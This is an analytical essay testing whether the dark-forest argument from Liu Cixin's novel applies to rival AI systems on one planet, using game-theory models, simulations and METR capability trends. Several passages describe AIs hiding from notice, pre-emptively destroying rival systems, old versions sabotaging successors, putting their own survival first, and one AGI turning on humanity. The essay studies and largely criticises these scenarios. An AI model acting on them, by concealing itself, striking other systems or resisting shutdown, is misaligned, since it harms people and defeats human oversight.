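# Why the interstellar dark-forest argument may not apply to rival AIs on one planet

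## The dark-forest argument and its use for rival AIs

According to the dark-forest argument, agents that want to survive and cannot verify each other's intentions should hide and should destroy any other agent they find. The argument's name and best-known form come from the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest* (2008), where it explains why humanity has never heard from anyone else in the galaxy. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the argument to AI. They expect powerful AI systems with conflicting goals to treat one another as Liu's civilizations do, although these systems would share one planet and much of its hardware and power supply.

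### The Fermi paradox and the novel

Liu's argument answers the Fermi paradox. Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. The journalist Robin George Andrews points out in *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?* that the universe is nearly 14 billion years old and the solar system only 4.6 billion, so other civilizations have had plenty of time to arise and spread. The scientist and novelist David Brin, in *Xenology*, cites a calculation by Eric Jones of Los Alamos that a species moving slowly between star systems could fill the galaxy within sixty million years. Yet nobody has found a signal, an artefact or the trace of a visit. Perhaps intelligent life is very rare, civilizations destroy themselves early, the distances are too great, or other civilizations exist but are keeping quiet.

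In the novel, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie gives the sociologist Luo Ji two axioms for a field she calls cosmic sociology. The first is that survival is every civilization's first need. The second is that civilizations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays the same. These axioms make civilizations competitors, but competitors can trade, or draw a border and keep to it. Liu adds two more ideas to explain why they would kill each other instead.

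One part of the argument is the chain of suspicion. Suppose civilization A finds civilization B and does not know whether B is hostile. A friendly message from B does not settle the question, since a hostile civilization would send the same message. Even if B is peaceful, it cannot tell whether A is, and may attack out of fear. A has to consider B's fear, B has to consider that A is doing so, and so on. Distance keeps them from resolving this by talking. If they are a hundred light-years apart, the round-trip delay for a signal and its reply is two hundred years.

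The argument also relies on the idea of a technological explosion. *Dark Forest Theory* (Changkun Ou, 2026) describes this as the possibility that a civilization's powers multiply in far less time than one exchange of messages takes. A neighbour that looks primitive may therefore be dangerous by the time anyone observes it, so leaving it alone is no longer safe.

Liu compares the universe to a forest at night. Every civilization is an armed hunter who moves quietly, is careful even about breathing, and, on meeting any other living thing, demon or infant, can only "open fire and eliminate them". Yet in the same book, which made the argument famous, two civilizations that have found each other reach a truce. Luo Ji saves Earth by threatening to broadcast the position of Trisolaris, the planet whose invasion fleet is on its way. The broadcast would reveal Earth's position too. The Trisolarans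 turn their fleet aside, and the truce holds because both civilizations fear whoever else is listening.

Liu had worked on the idea long before. Bogna Konior (2026), in *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet*, recounts that in the early 1990s he wrote a computer simulation that reduced each civilization to a single point and placed 350,000 of them within a radius of 100,000 light-years. It ran for hours on his 286 computer, and he concluded that deadly conflict was unavoidable. Because he had no observed civilizations to check the simulation against, that result can only have followed from the rules he put in.

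### Silence and pre-emption

The fear is older than the novel. In 1983 Brin published a scholarly review, "The Great Silence", which listed "deadly probes" among the possible answers to Fermi's question. In *Xenology* Brin traces the idea to science fiction. Fred Saberhagen wrote of Berserkers, killing machines that some civilization might release by accident. In Gregory Benford's variant, a paranoid species sends out probes that copy themselves, fill the galaxy, home in on new radio traffic and bomb its source. *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecturer's summary of the 1983 paper, says that one paranoid species in 10,000 would fit everything astronomers have seen. The other 9,999 need not be violent, but they have a reason to be careful about leaking radio waves.

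This is a smaller claim than Liu's. **Silence** is the conclusion that an agent does better to hide than to reveal itself. **Pre-emption** is the conclusion that an agent that has found another should strike first, where a strike is an attempt to end the other's ability to act. Brin's probes give everyone a reason for silence, but only the paranoid species that built them has a reason for pre-emption. The economics writer Noah Smith makes the same distinction in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* (2024), arguing that it makes sense to fear a genocidal species but that it does not follow that every species should become one. The argument for pre-emption requires peaceful agents to kill out of fear as well. Ou, who rebuilt the argument as a formal game, also found the case for silence stronger, with striking the safer choice only when strikes usually succeed.

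A writer who applies "the dark forest" to AI may mean either conclusion, and they point to very different futures.

### How the argument reached AI

The investor Albert Wenger uses the dark forest to mean silence. His short post *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (Continuations, February 2025) responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had argued for a Manhattan Project to build an artificial superintelligence (ASI). Wenger uses the nuclear comparison to argue for many ASIs instead. In his account, the world avoided nuclear war because early leaks gave Russia the bomb too, which made attacking suicidal. He argues that each ASI would similarly see that a bid for domination invites attack from the others, so it would stay dark, which for an AI means holding enough resources to pursue its aims but too few to be highly visible. He admits that a group of ASIs might gang up on humanity, but still finds it "somewhat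 reassuring" that a world with many of them could be stable.

Hiding fits poorly with deterrence, though. Nuclear powers deter each other because each knows that the other has the bomb. An AI that nobody has detected cannot threaten anyone in particular. It can deter only as one of the unknown others that a would-be dominator has to worry about. That may be enough, as it is for the Trisolarans, but it differs from the Cold War deterrence that Wenger appeals to.

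In a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous A. Nobody expects pre-emption between artificial general intelligences (AGIs) to be nearly certain. In the essay's scenario, the attacking system conceals itself while it maps its target's processors, network connections and backups, and it waits if it cannot account for every copy. It then makes one overwhelming strike that is over in seconds, using hacked robots, drones or unwitting human helpers to deal with offline storage. Engineers find a dead system with no visible cause and start again. The war ends with a single AGI, which turns on humanity because people could always build another. The essay closes by offering this as a possible solution to the Fermi paradox, which the dark-forest argument was originally meant to explain.

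A. Nobody accepts that AGIs may be able to cooperate, but argues that even if 99% of them preferred to, a single one intent on destroying the rest would force all of them to strike first, and that some company or state is bound to build one. This step is weaker than it looks. If the other systems know which one is hostile, they have reason to strike it or band together against it, and much less reason to strike one another. General war follows only if they cannot tell which system is hostile, which again assumes the chain of suspicion that the essay does not establish for AI. The theory is also hard to test. According to A. Nobody, the first sign of the war would be advanced AI projects failing for no apparent reason, but a capable attacker would make such failures look ordinary, so very little could count against the theory. A. Nobody does concede that hidden backups would make permanent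 destruction hard to guarantee.

"AGI Battle Royale", a forum post by titotal, reaches a similar fight from the AIs' conflicting goals, without using the space analogy. If one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants pencils, at most one of them can succeed. The same holds for two versions of one program. If the engineers change the goal in an update, the old version stands to lose everything to the new one. Every release therefore adds an enemy, which makes waiting risky. In titotal's simple model, an AI's chance of defeating humanity starts at, say, 1% and doubles every year, and its chance of final victory is that figure divided by the effective number of rivals. An AI whose power grows faster than the field of rivals should wait until its power levels off and then attack. An AI whose power grows more slowly than the field has its best odds on its first day and should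 attack at once, however poor those odds are. The pressure to strike early therefore falls on the weak AIs, whereas Liu's strong civilizations kill weak ones for fear of what they may become.

This table from titotal shows the payoffs for two AIs deciding whether to hold off and gather strength together. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the AI choosing the row, the second is the payoff to its rival, and 50:50 means an even chance in the final contest.

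| | Rival attacks first | Rival waits and grows |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack first** | 20:20 | 51:10 |
| **Wait and grow** | 10:51 | 50:50 |

Attacking scores higher whatever the rival does: 20 against 10 if the rival attacks, and 51 against 50 if it waits. So both attack and end up with 20 each, when they could have had 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. But titotal made the numbers up for illustration, and attacking a peaceful rival gains only one point. If a strike also loses the attacker two points, the 51 becomes 49. Each side then does better by waiting if the other waits, and peace can hold as long as each expects the other to wait. Much of the question about rival AIs is therefore whether attacking a peaceful rival would be better than leaving it alone.

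The war that titotal expects would also be noisy, with premature attacks, old versions sabotaging new ones, and AIs reporting each other to humans to win their trust. If one system came close to victory, the others might join forces to stop it. A. Nobody and titotal agree about the motive for war but disagree about whether anyone would notice it, which suggests that the motive alone doesn't determine much about how the war would unfold. titotal also notes that all these AIs depend on computers, the internet and electricity, which humanity lived without for thousands of years. This shared dependence has no counterpart in Liu's forest. If people could shut everything off at once, every AI would stop running, though titotal leaves open whether early AIs could prevent that.

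The comparison also appears in more academic writing. Rupendra Dhillon's *A Silent Universe and the Future of AGI* bases a framework for aligning AGI partly on the conjecture that civilizations last only if they are hard to detect. Harvey Dam's *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) asks whether an agent should strike another when each can harm the other, and finds that earlier answers disagree. Its analysis includes open networks of autonomous software agents.

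### AI rivals and their owners

**AI rivals** are AI systems with conflicting goals that can harm each other. A company or state may run them, or they may act outside anyone's control. Arguments about them easily become arguments about their owners. For example, A. Nobody moves from AGIs that fear each other to governments that commission a hunter.

The contest between states and the contest between AIs have different stakes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers the one between states. A state could attack its rival's data centres, but China and the United States, which lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and eliminating the rival's AI programme might not be feasible. A state that has lost its data centres still has its territory, army and missiles. The same attack could destroy an AI running in those data centres, or barely set it back if a copy survives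 elsewhere. A company that loses a model loses an asset. It can rebuild, go to court or go bankrupt, none of which is extinction in the sense Liu's first axiom requires.

An AI system may also depend on its owner for power and hardware, and the owner may be able to retrain it or switch it off. Conflicts between AI systems need not match conflicts between companies. The old and new versions in titotal's example belong to the same firm, and two competing firms could run systems that have no conflict with each other. Anyone arguing for pre-emption therefore has to specify whose survival is at stake and who decides to strike. If a government orders the strike, its fears and losses matter, but if an AI system acts on its own, the argument depends on what that system could lose and whether it cares about its own survival.

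### An argument already in doubt for space

Smith thinks the dark-forest argument fails even among the stars. Space is mostly transparent, he points out, so a civilization with good telescopes can inspect other stars without waiting for anyone to broadcast. He estimates that seeing details one centimetre across on a world ten light-years away would take an interferometer, a set of linked telescopes, the size of Saturn's orbit, but large structures and energy-hungry machines would be much easier to spot. If the most advanced civilizations destroy whatever they can see, then humanity, which has never tried to hide, should already be gone. And if fear keeps all of them small and quiet, he argues, none is left to destroy the others. He concludes that the dark forest is not a robust equilibrium, meaning that the behaviour it describes would not last once everyone followed it.

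Scientists Andrews interviewed have similar doubts. The astrophysicist Moiya McTier thinks it unlikely that every civilization, and every faction within each one, would make the same fearful decision. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, which searches for alien signals, doubts that a technological world could hide, and finds it odd that civilizations so far apart would feel any need to attack first.

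I think Smith's question about who does the exterminating weakens the argument for striking first more than the argument for staying silent, since a single well-hidden killer with a weapon that needs few resources would be enough to keep everyone else quiet.

It applies equally to Wenger's quiet superintelligences, because systems that stay small to avoid notice may be too small to punish one that grows.

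Other weaknesses depend on where the rivals live. *Broadcasting in the Dark Forest* (2016) picks out the speed-of-light limit on travel and communication as an assumption that the novel never quite states, and without which contact might be cheap enough for cooperation to last. Between computers on one planet that limit hardly bites. Nearness can also work the other way. Civilizations with a galaxy to share may never need the same asteroid, as Shostak's point about distance implies, whereas two AI systems on Earth may well want the same chips and the same electricity. The argument could therefore fail for AI rivals because it was never sound, or because something true between stars is false on Earth, and parts of it could hold better here than they do in space. These are the premises to check:

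- Each rival puts its own survival first, and the rivals compete for finite resources.
- No rival can verify another's intentions.
- The round-trip delay is too long for talk or repeated dealings to build trust.
- A weak rival can overtake a strong one before the strong one finds out.
- A rival that keeps quiet is hard to find.
- A strike usually ends its target for good and costs its author little.
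- A strike does not damage its author through things that both sides depend on.
- No authority enforces agreements, and no third party that learns of a strike will act against the striker.

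## Setting out the premises and what each conclusion needs

Some of these premises matter more than others. Liu's novel does not separate them, but Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* does, by turning the argument into a game between two civilizations. Ou checked the formal claims in Lean, a computer program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the ones before. The check does not show whether the assumptions are true of any real universe or AI.

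### Why the two axioms are not enough

Ou takes the survival axiom to mean that a civilization prefers any outcome in which it survives to any in which it does not, so no amount of wealth or knowledge makes up for extinction. The other axiom, growth with finite resources, is the same as in the novel.

Ou describes four situations in which two civilizations might live in peace even though both axioms hold. If each can verify that the other will not strike, neither has a reason to strike. If someone punishes treaty-breakers harshly enough, a treaty can hold. If strikes almost never succeed, there is no point in launching one. And if the two deal with each other often, each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Resources are finite and survival comes first in all four cases, so the axioms produce at most some pressure towards conflict.

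Ou adds five conditions to rule such cases out:

- **No enforcer.** Nobody can hold civilizations to an agreement or punish them for breaking it.
- **Unverifiable intentions.** As in the chain of suspicion, a message leaves the odds that its sender is hostile exactly where they were.
- **Light-speed lag.** Messages take so long that whatever one side knows about the other is out of date.
- **Technological explosion.** Growth has a random part that can be very large, so present weakness puts no ceiling on future strength.
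- **First-mover advantage.** Once two civilizations have located each other, there are some circumstances in which striking first leaves a civilization better off than waiting.

If any one of the five conditions is dropped, silence or pre-emption can fail. The condition about first-mover advantage nearly assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Ou avoids this circularity by working out when moving first is an advantage, and those circumstances are narrower than the novel suggests.

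The equations don't include finite resources. Ou thinks that competition for resources plausibly makes other civilizations more dangerous, but admits that the derivation doesn't prove it. So anyone who argues that AI rivals are dangerous because they will want the same chips and electricity also has to show that the scarcity makes a strike more likely.

### The striking threshold

Suppose two civilizations have found each other, and each must either strike or wait. A strike destroys its target with probability q, the **strike success**, which is the same for both sides. A civilization loses M, its **survival value**, if it is destroyed, and K, the **strike cost**, if it launches a strike. Let r be the probability that the other side strikes.

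A civilization that waits dies only if the other side strikes and the strike succeeds. Its expected payoff is −rqM. A civilization that strikes removes the danger with probability q. With probability 1 − q its strike fails and gives it away, and the target's return strike then kills it with probability q. Its expected payoff is −(1 − q)qM − K. Striking is therefore better when

rqM > (1 − q)qM + K.

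Dividing both sides by qM gives the **striking threshold**:

r* = 1 − q + K/(qM).

A civilization does better to strike only if it puts the chance of an attack above r*. As M grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, but the threshold never falls below 1 − q. With q = 0.7, it stays at about 0.3 or higher however much the civilization values its survival. A larger M raises the stakes of both choices, because a failed strike can get the attacker killed too. If striking were safe, any fear of extinction would justify shooting first.

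The formula favors the attacker in one respect, because its payoff does not contain r. This amounts to assuming that a civilization that decides to strike always lands its blow first. If both sides launched at once and their strikes crossed on the way, striking would save neither.

### Why restraint and war can both be stable

The **base threat**, π, is the probability of facing a civilization that will strike no matter what one does. Ou combines p, the chance that the other side is hostile now, with γ, the chance that a peaceful one becomes a lethal threat before anyone can check. The formula is π = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ), so if both risks are 5%, π is just under 10%. Ou concedes that counting γ this way assumes a civilization that becomes able to destroy others is also willing to do so. That is a big assumption to carry over to AI rivals, because a system can become more capable without changing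 its goals.

Other civilizations would strike only out of fear. Here are the risks for a civilization facing one of unknown type, with q = 0.7, π = 0.1 and a strike cost too small to matter:

| What a peaceful but fearful rival would do | Chance that the other side strikes | Risk of dying after waiting | Risk of dying after striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10% | 7% | 21% |
| Strike or wait with equal probability | 55% | 38.5% | 21% |
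| Strike | 100% | 70% | 21% |

Striking is three times as dangerous as waiting if fearful rivals hold their fire, but waiting is more than three times as dangerous as striking if they all strike, so in either case nobody has a reason to change course. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Both sides prefer peace, since both survive it, but each needs to be confident enough that the other will hold its fire. In this example, striking becomes the better choice once more than 22% of otherwise peaceful civilizations would strike.

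A choice is **risk-dominant** if it is the better reply when the other side is equally likely to do either thing. The chance of an attack is then π + (1 − π)/2, or (1 + π)/2, and striking is risk-dominant when r* is below that. For large M this simplifies to

q > (1 − π)/2.

When π = 0.1, striking is risk-dominant if its probability of success is above 0.45. It is therefore risk-dominant at 0.7, even though restraint is also stable and better for everyone.

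Ou focuses on even odds because of a 1993 theorem by the economists Carlsson and van Damme, even though real rivals will rarely think each other's choice a coin toss. Suppose each civilization has a slightly imprecise estimate of q. A civilization whose estimate falls exactly at the point where it would switch from waiting to striking cannot tell whether the other's estimate is a little higher or a little lower, so it has to give even odds to the other side striking. Ou proves that each side will then strike whenever its estimate exceeds (1 − π)/2. Two civilizations that would both rather live in peace can therefore attack each other without malice or faulty reasoning. I think this is a better case for pre-emption than the one in the novel.

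Whether restraint holds depends heavily on the parameter values. With π = 0.1 and a large M, restraint is risk-dominant when q is below 0.45. Between 0.45 and 0.9, both outcomes are stable, but striking is risk-dominant. Above 0.9, the striking threshold falls below the base threat, so restraint is no longer stable. The strike cost also matters. At q = 0.7, striking stops being risk-dominant once that cost exceeds 17.5% of the survival value, and above 49% it is not worth striking even a rival that is certain to attack.

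A. Nobody claims that one AGI in a hundred bent on destroying the rest would force all of them to strike first. By the same formulas, with a base threat of 1%, restraint remains stable unless strikes succeed more than 99% of the time. Striking becomes risk-dominant at a success rate of about 49.5%, so the claim has some basis, but "force" is too strong.

The novel reaches war by a different route, the chain of suspicion, which Ou at first accepted. The version published in April 2026 assumed that the share of peaceful civilizations willing to strike out of fear always equals the current estimate of the danger. Starting from a base threat of 10%, the estimate rises to 19%, then 27%, and eventually approaches certainty. The algebra is correct, but the assumption requires some peaceful civilizations to strike when they have almost nothing to fear. If every peaceful civilization has a threshold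 of 30%, below which it won't strike, then none strikes at 10%, and the estimate stays there however long they think about each other's fears. Ou corrected this in September 2026. Suspicion grows to certainty only if the base threat already exceeds the threshold, or if enough civilizations are nervous that each round of fear leads more of them to strike.

### Why silence needs less than pre-emption

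Before anyone has found anyone, a civilization chooses between revealing itself and hiding. Let λR be its chance of detection if it reveals itself and λH its chance if it hides. Let ρD be its risk of extinction once another civilization has detected it, and ρ0 its risk while nobody has. B is what it would gain from open contact, and C is what hiding costs. Hiding is better when

(λR − λH)(ρD − ρ0)M > B + C.

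The left side is the added chance of detection, times the added danger from detection, times the survival value M. Even if no peaceful civilization attacks, hostile ones will, so detection leads to death with a probability of at least πq, which is 7% in the running example. Suppose that broadcasting raises the chance of detection from 10% to 60%, and that an undetected civilization is safe. The expected loss from broadcasting is then at least 3.5% of M. If M is enormous, no plausible gain from contact makes up for that loss.

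Silence requires only that some hostile civilizations exist, that their strikes sometimes succeed, that hiding makes detection less likely, and that survival is worth far more than contact. It does not require a chain of suspicion or strikes that usually succeed. If q were only 0.3, restraint would be risk-dominant after detection, but broadcasting would still carry an expected loss of 1.5% of the survival value. Ou concludes that when strikes usually fail, civilizations still hide but no longer hunt one another.

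The last of these requirements, the condition for hiding, is strict because M has to outweigh everything a civilization could gain by being open. In the striking threshold, M only reduces the weight of the strike cost. If the gains from contact and the cost of hiding together come to 5% of the survival value, then a 3.5% loss is worth bearing and the civilization should broadcast. The case for silence therefore depends more on the survival axiom than the case for pre-emption does. This could matter a good deal for an AI system that needs customers or needs people to give it hardware.

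Navarro and Pereau reach a stronger result in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, where staying hidden is best whatever the others do. Dam, who compared sixteen treatments of whether to strike first, notes that in several of their games, revealing one's position leads to destruction. Under that assumption, hiding is almost certain to be the best choice. Ou's condition is more useful for analysing rival AIs because it doesn't assume how large the danger is.

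### Two simulated universes

Ou also tested the argument in two simulations, with twelve runs of 3,000 steps for each setting. In one, a hundred civilizations sit at random positions. They don't reason. Each inherits two traits: whether it broadcasts, and whether it strikes whatever it detects. Light takes time to travel between them. A failed strike draws a return strike, and any strike may expose the attacker to everyone else. Copies of survivors replace dead civilizations, and survivors that have had many peaceful contacts are copied most. Each trait has a small chance of changing at birth.

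With 10% of civilizations hostile and q = 0.7, the share of civilizations that broadcast fell from 70% to at most 5% in every run, which fits the case for silence. But the tendency to strike also fell, to 2% or less, even though q was well above 0.45, the value at which striking becomes risk-dominant.

The two results differ because the theorem concerns civilizations that have found each other, whereas discovery in the simulation was usually one-sided. Most strikes killed a civilization that had not noticed the attacker, and attackers were killed when their strikes failed or they were exposed. Liu's hunter shoots a stranger on sight whether or not the stranger has seen him, so his situation is closer to the simulation than to the theorem. Striking persisted only when Ou made 30% of civilizations hostile, raised q to 0.95 and made strikes invisible to third parties. Even then, strikers were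 a majority of the non-hostile civilizations in only four of the twelve runs. When there were no hostile civilizations and enough to gain from contact, most civilizations kept broadcasting.

In the other simulation, civilizations start small, grow using resources they share with their neighbours, and occasionally jump to five times their previous capability. Larger civilizations are easier to find, and a strike is more likely to succeed the stronger the attacker is relative to its target. Each civilization starts by believing that almost nobody strikes and revises that belief as it watches others. It applies Ou's formulas, extended to allow for unequal strength, one-sided discovery and exposure.

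Most civilizations in this universe learned to stay silent. Among those that had lived at least 100 steps, a median of 10% still broadcast. Those in hiding had seen strikes, and their median estimate of the chance that a discovered civilization is destroyed was 13%. Those that were broadcasting still held their starting estimate of 0.5%.

Pre-emption came back too, though almost entirely against the weak. A non-hostile civilization struck 68% of the civilizations it found that were at least five times smaller than itself, and 60% of those two to five times smaller. It struck 1% of its peers and none that were larger. Only 13% of newcomers lived for 100 steps, most of the rest having been killed before they had found anyone themselves. Ou varied the settings to see what drove this:

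| Setting | Median share of discoveries that non-hostile civilizations struck |
|---|---|
| Default, with K/M = 0.0005 | 36% |
| No hostile civilizations | 37% |
| No technological explosion | 18% |
| Each strike has a 60% chance of exposing its author to others | 14% |
| Civilizations never revise their beliefs | 14% |
| K/M = 0.05 | 1% |
| Everyone has the same fixed capability | 0% |

Removing the hostile civilizations made almost no difference, but raising the strike cost from 0.05% to 5% of the survival value nearly ended pre-emption. The threshold formula helps explain why. If the rival's strikes succeed with a lower probability, q′, the same derivation gives a threshold of 1 − q + K/(q′M). Suppose a strong civilization's strikes work 99% of the time and a weak one's work 10% of the time. When K/M is 0.0005, the strong one should strike if it puts the chance of an attack above 1.5%.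 When K/M is 0.05, it should wait unless that chance exceeds 51%. Because the weak civilization's attack would probably fail, even a modest strike cost is hard to justify.

Ou picked these settings and offers the runs as illustrations only. By default, an attacker loses very little by striking, an assumption that nothing observed in space supports. But the pattern suggests that, on Earth, a leading AI that could remove a weak rival at almost no loss to itself would be more worrying than two evenly matched systems, and that it matters a lot whether the attacker would lose 0.05% or 5% of what it has at stake.

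### When each side reasons about the other

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, looked more closely at a single pair of civilizations. A Hobbesian trap is a situation in which each side attacks because it fears that the other will. In their model, each civilization's technology level grows along an S-shaped curve. At each step, one civilization is picked at random to attack, hide or do nothing. An attack always destroys a weaker target within range and never harms a stronger one. Nothing takes time to travel. Each side knows where the other is, so hiding only makes a civilization look weaker than it is. A civilization that is destroyed loses 1 point. Kuusela and Roy also vary the penalty for attacking, which they think of as mostly moral.

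Each civilization plans by simulating many possible futures, using its beliefs about how strong the other is and how the other reasons. A level-1 reasoner assumes the other acts at random, and a level-2 reasoner assumes the other is a level-1 reasoner.

Attacks made up roughly half of all actions when they brought a reward, but were rare when they carried a penalty. Kuusela and Roy then set up a case in which the weaker civilization might overtake the stronger one. With no penalty for attacking, the stronger side always attacked. That fits Ou's formula, where a strike that carries no penalty and cannot fail has a threshold of zero, so any fear is enough. With a penalty of 0.1, a level-1 stronger side attacked more often the surer it was that the other would overtake it. A level-2 stronger side never attacked, because it could work out that its rival, facing the same penalty, would gain nothing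 by attacking after overtaking it.

Finally, they made each side assign a 50% chance to the other being selfish, meaning that it lost nothing by attacking. The level-2 strong side attacked in 14% to 23% of trials when it put the chance of being overtaken above 75%, and in at most 6% otherwise. The margins of error are just under 25 percentage points either way, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The evidence for silence is again better than the evidence for pre-emption, because the weak side's behaviour changed more clearly. It hid in 31% to 50% of trials, compared with at most 8% when it knew whether the other was selfish.

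The paper's title suggests that thinking about the other side's thinking makes the trap worse. In these trials, such thinking stopped the attacks when each side knew the other's motives, and some attacks returned only when the sides lost that knowledge. I therefore think the uncertainty is more to blame than the reasoning.

In both models, a strong civilization may attack a weak one for fear of what it will become, but the conditions for attack differ. With attacks costing 0.1, Kuusela and Roy's level-2 strong side attacks only if it doubts the other's motives. In Ou's second simulation, strong civilizations strike just as often when no hostile civilization exists, although they cannot tell that none does. A strike cost of 5% of the survival value nearly ended pre-emption in Ou's simulation, while a cost of 10% still left some attacks in Kuusela and Roy's model. This may be partly because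 Kuusela and Roy tell the strong side how likely the other is to overtake it and guarantee that its attack will work, whereas Ou's civilizations have to judge the danger from the strikes they happen to see. Depth of reasoning changes the result in Kuusela and Roy's model but does not affect which outcomes are stable in Ou's theorem.

### Whether an AI system would put survival first

Both models assume agents that want above all to survive. Dam defends this assumption by arguing that survival is the only thing one can assume about agents that have survived. The defence is weaker for AI, because a company may keep a system running whether or not the system has any interest in its own survival. Dam also allows for "hostiles", agents that want to reduce what others can do and do not value their own survival as such. An AI of that kind would belong to the base threat, since it would not need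 to be afraid in order to strike.

An AI system with a goal in the world, such as making paperclips, will usually have a reason to keep running, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is destroyed. But M is then only as large as the harm its loss would do to the goal. If a successor with the same goal would achieve 90% of what the original could, M falls to a tenth of its former size. A loss from striking that used to equal 5% of M now equals 50% of it. With q = 0.7, this raises the striking threshold from 37% to slightly above 100%, so no amount of fear would justify a strike. The old version in titotal's example is in the opposite position, because its successor has a different goal.

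Ou expects the argument's extreme conclusions to soften if a civilization will trade some of its safety for other aims. That seems right for silence, since a smaller M makes openness easier to justify. But other aims can strengthen the case for pre-emption. In Ou's model, a civilization gains only safety by destroying a rival, whereas an AI that wants resources for its goal would also gain the rival's share.

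Suppose an AI would achieve its whole goal with all the resources and half of it with half of them, and its rival would never strike first. If the AI accepts an even division, it gets 0.5. If striking itself loses it nothing and q = 0.7, an attack gives it everything 70% of the time. The rival's return strike destroys it 21% of the time, and in the remaining 9% both survive and divide the resources evenly. Attacking therefore gets it 0.745 on average, which is better than sharing even though the rival poses no threat. This is closer to titotal's prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt, and reassurance would not help.

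The answer changes if the goal is easier to satisfy. If half the resources are enough to achieve 90% of the goal, an even division is worth 0.9 and a strike only about 0.78, so the AI should accept the division. Whether an AI would share therefore depends on how much more of its goal it could achieve with extra resources, which we can't infer just from knowing that it has a goal. An AI that wants to make paperclips has less reason to settle for half, because twice the metal makes twice as many. An AI that wanted to run one laboratory well might have little use for a second laboratory.

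Even if two AIs would each be content with a share, they need some way to hold each other to the deal. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* considers agents that can inspect each other and make credible commitments. In one example, a program cooperates if the other program's source code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program will cooperate, and neither would gain by changing its code. Present systems cannot inspect each other and commit in this way, and the paper presents its results as an upper limit on how well advanced AI systems might cooperate.

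### Which premise supports which conclusion

The table below lists the premises from the previous section and shows where each fits in Ou's model. Survival and finite resources are on separate lines.

| Premise | Place in the model | Silence | Pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rival puts its own survival first | Large M | Needs it, or the gains from openness may outweigh the danger | Needs it only to make K/M small; a desire for resources can replace it |
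| Rivals compete for finite resources | None, though scarcity may raise π | Little direct support | Little direct support, unless a strike wins the rival's share |
| No rival can verify another's intentions | Keeps π above zero | Needs it | Needs it where fear is the motive |
| The round-trip delay is too long to build trust | Rules out frequent dealings | Does not need it if some rivals are hostile | Needs it, since repeated dealings can make restraint pay |
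| A weak rival can overtake a strong one unnoticed | Raises γ, and so π | Does not need it if some rivals are hostile | Gets strong support, above all for strikes on the weak |
| A quiet rival is hard to find | λR greater than λH | Needs it | Does not need it, since it concerns rivals already found |
| A strike usually ends its target and costs little | High q, low K/M | Needs only some strikes to succeed | Needs it: for large M, q must exceed (1 − π)/2 for striking to be risk-dominant |
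| A strike does not damage its author through things both sides depend on | Keeps K low | Does not need it if some rivals would strike anyway | Needs it |
| No authority or third party acts against the striker | No further penalty for striking | Does not need it; more potential attackers strengthen the case for hiding | Needs it |

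## Delay, growth and trust between rivals

In Liu's argument, distance keeps civilizations from building trust and gives each of them time to become dangerous before the other finds out. Messages between computers on Earth arrive almost at once, but fast communication alone may not solve either problem. An AI system that can question its rival several times a second may still need months to discover that the rival has broken an agreement, because the rival can lie in its answers.

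### How much a rival can grow unseen

The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light-years away, so anyone who sends a question there waits at least 8.5 years for the answer. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, and the far side of the Earth is 20,000 kilometres away, so a round trip takes about 0.2 seconds. Real cables take detours, but the interstellar delay is still roughly a billion times as long.

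What matters is how much a rival can change in that time. The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It records how long skilled people take over a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update for November, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by these amounts during four different delays:

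| Delay | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 years (a reply from the nearest star) | 28 | About 340 million times |
| Three months (a slow discovery of a broken agreement) | 0.83 | 78% |
| One day | 0.009 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 seconds (a reply from the far side of the Earth) | 0.00000002 | 0.0000015% |

The top row is not a forecast. The best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, and 28 more doublings would take that past a million years. But the contrast between the rows would hold even if the doubling time were off by a lot. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With that margin, there would be between 26 and 31 doublings in 8.5 years. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities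 (again)*, puts the trend from 2019 through 2025 at a little under two doublings a year. Even at that slower rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of tens of thousands before a reply came back from Proxima.

Task length is not strategic power, however. A conflict also requires judging what an opponent will do, and models are weaker at that. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The measure may overstate their ability even at ordinary research work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. For tasks that models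 complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Doubling an AI's time horizon might therefore add very little to its ability to destroy a rival, or it might add a great deal if the AI had been just short of breaking through the rival's defences.

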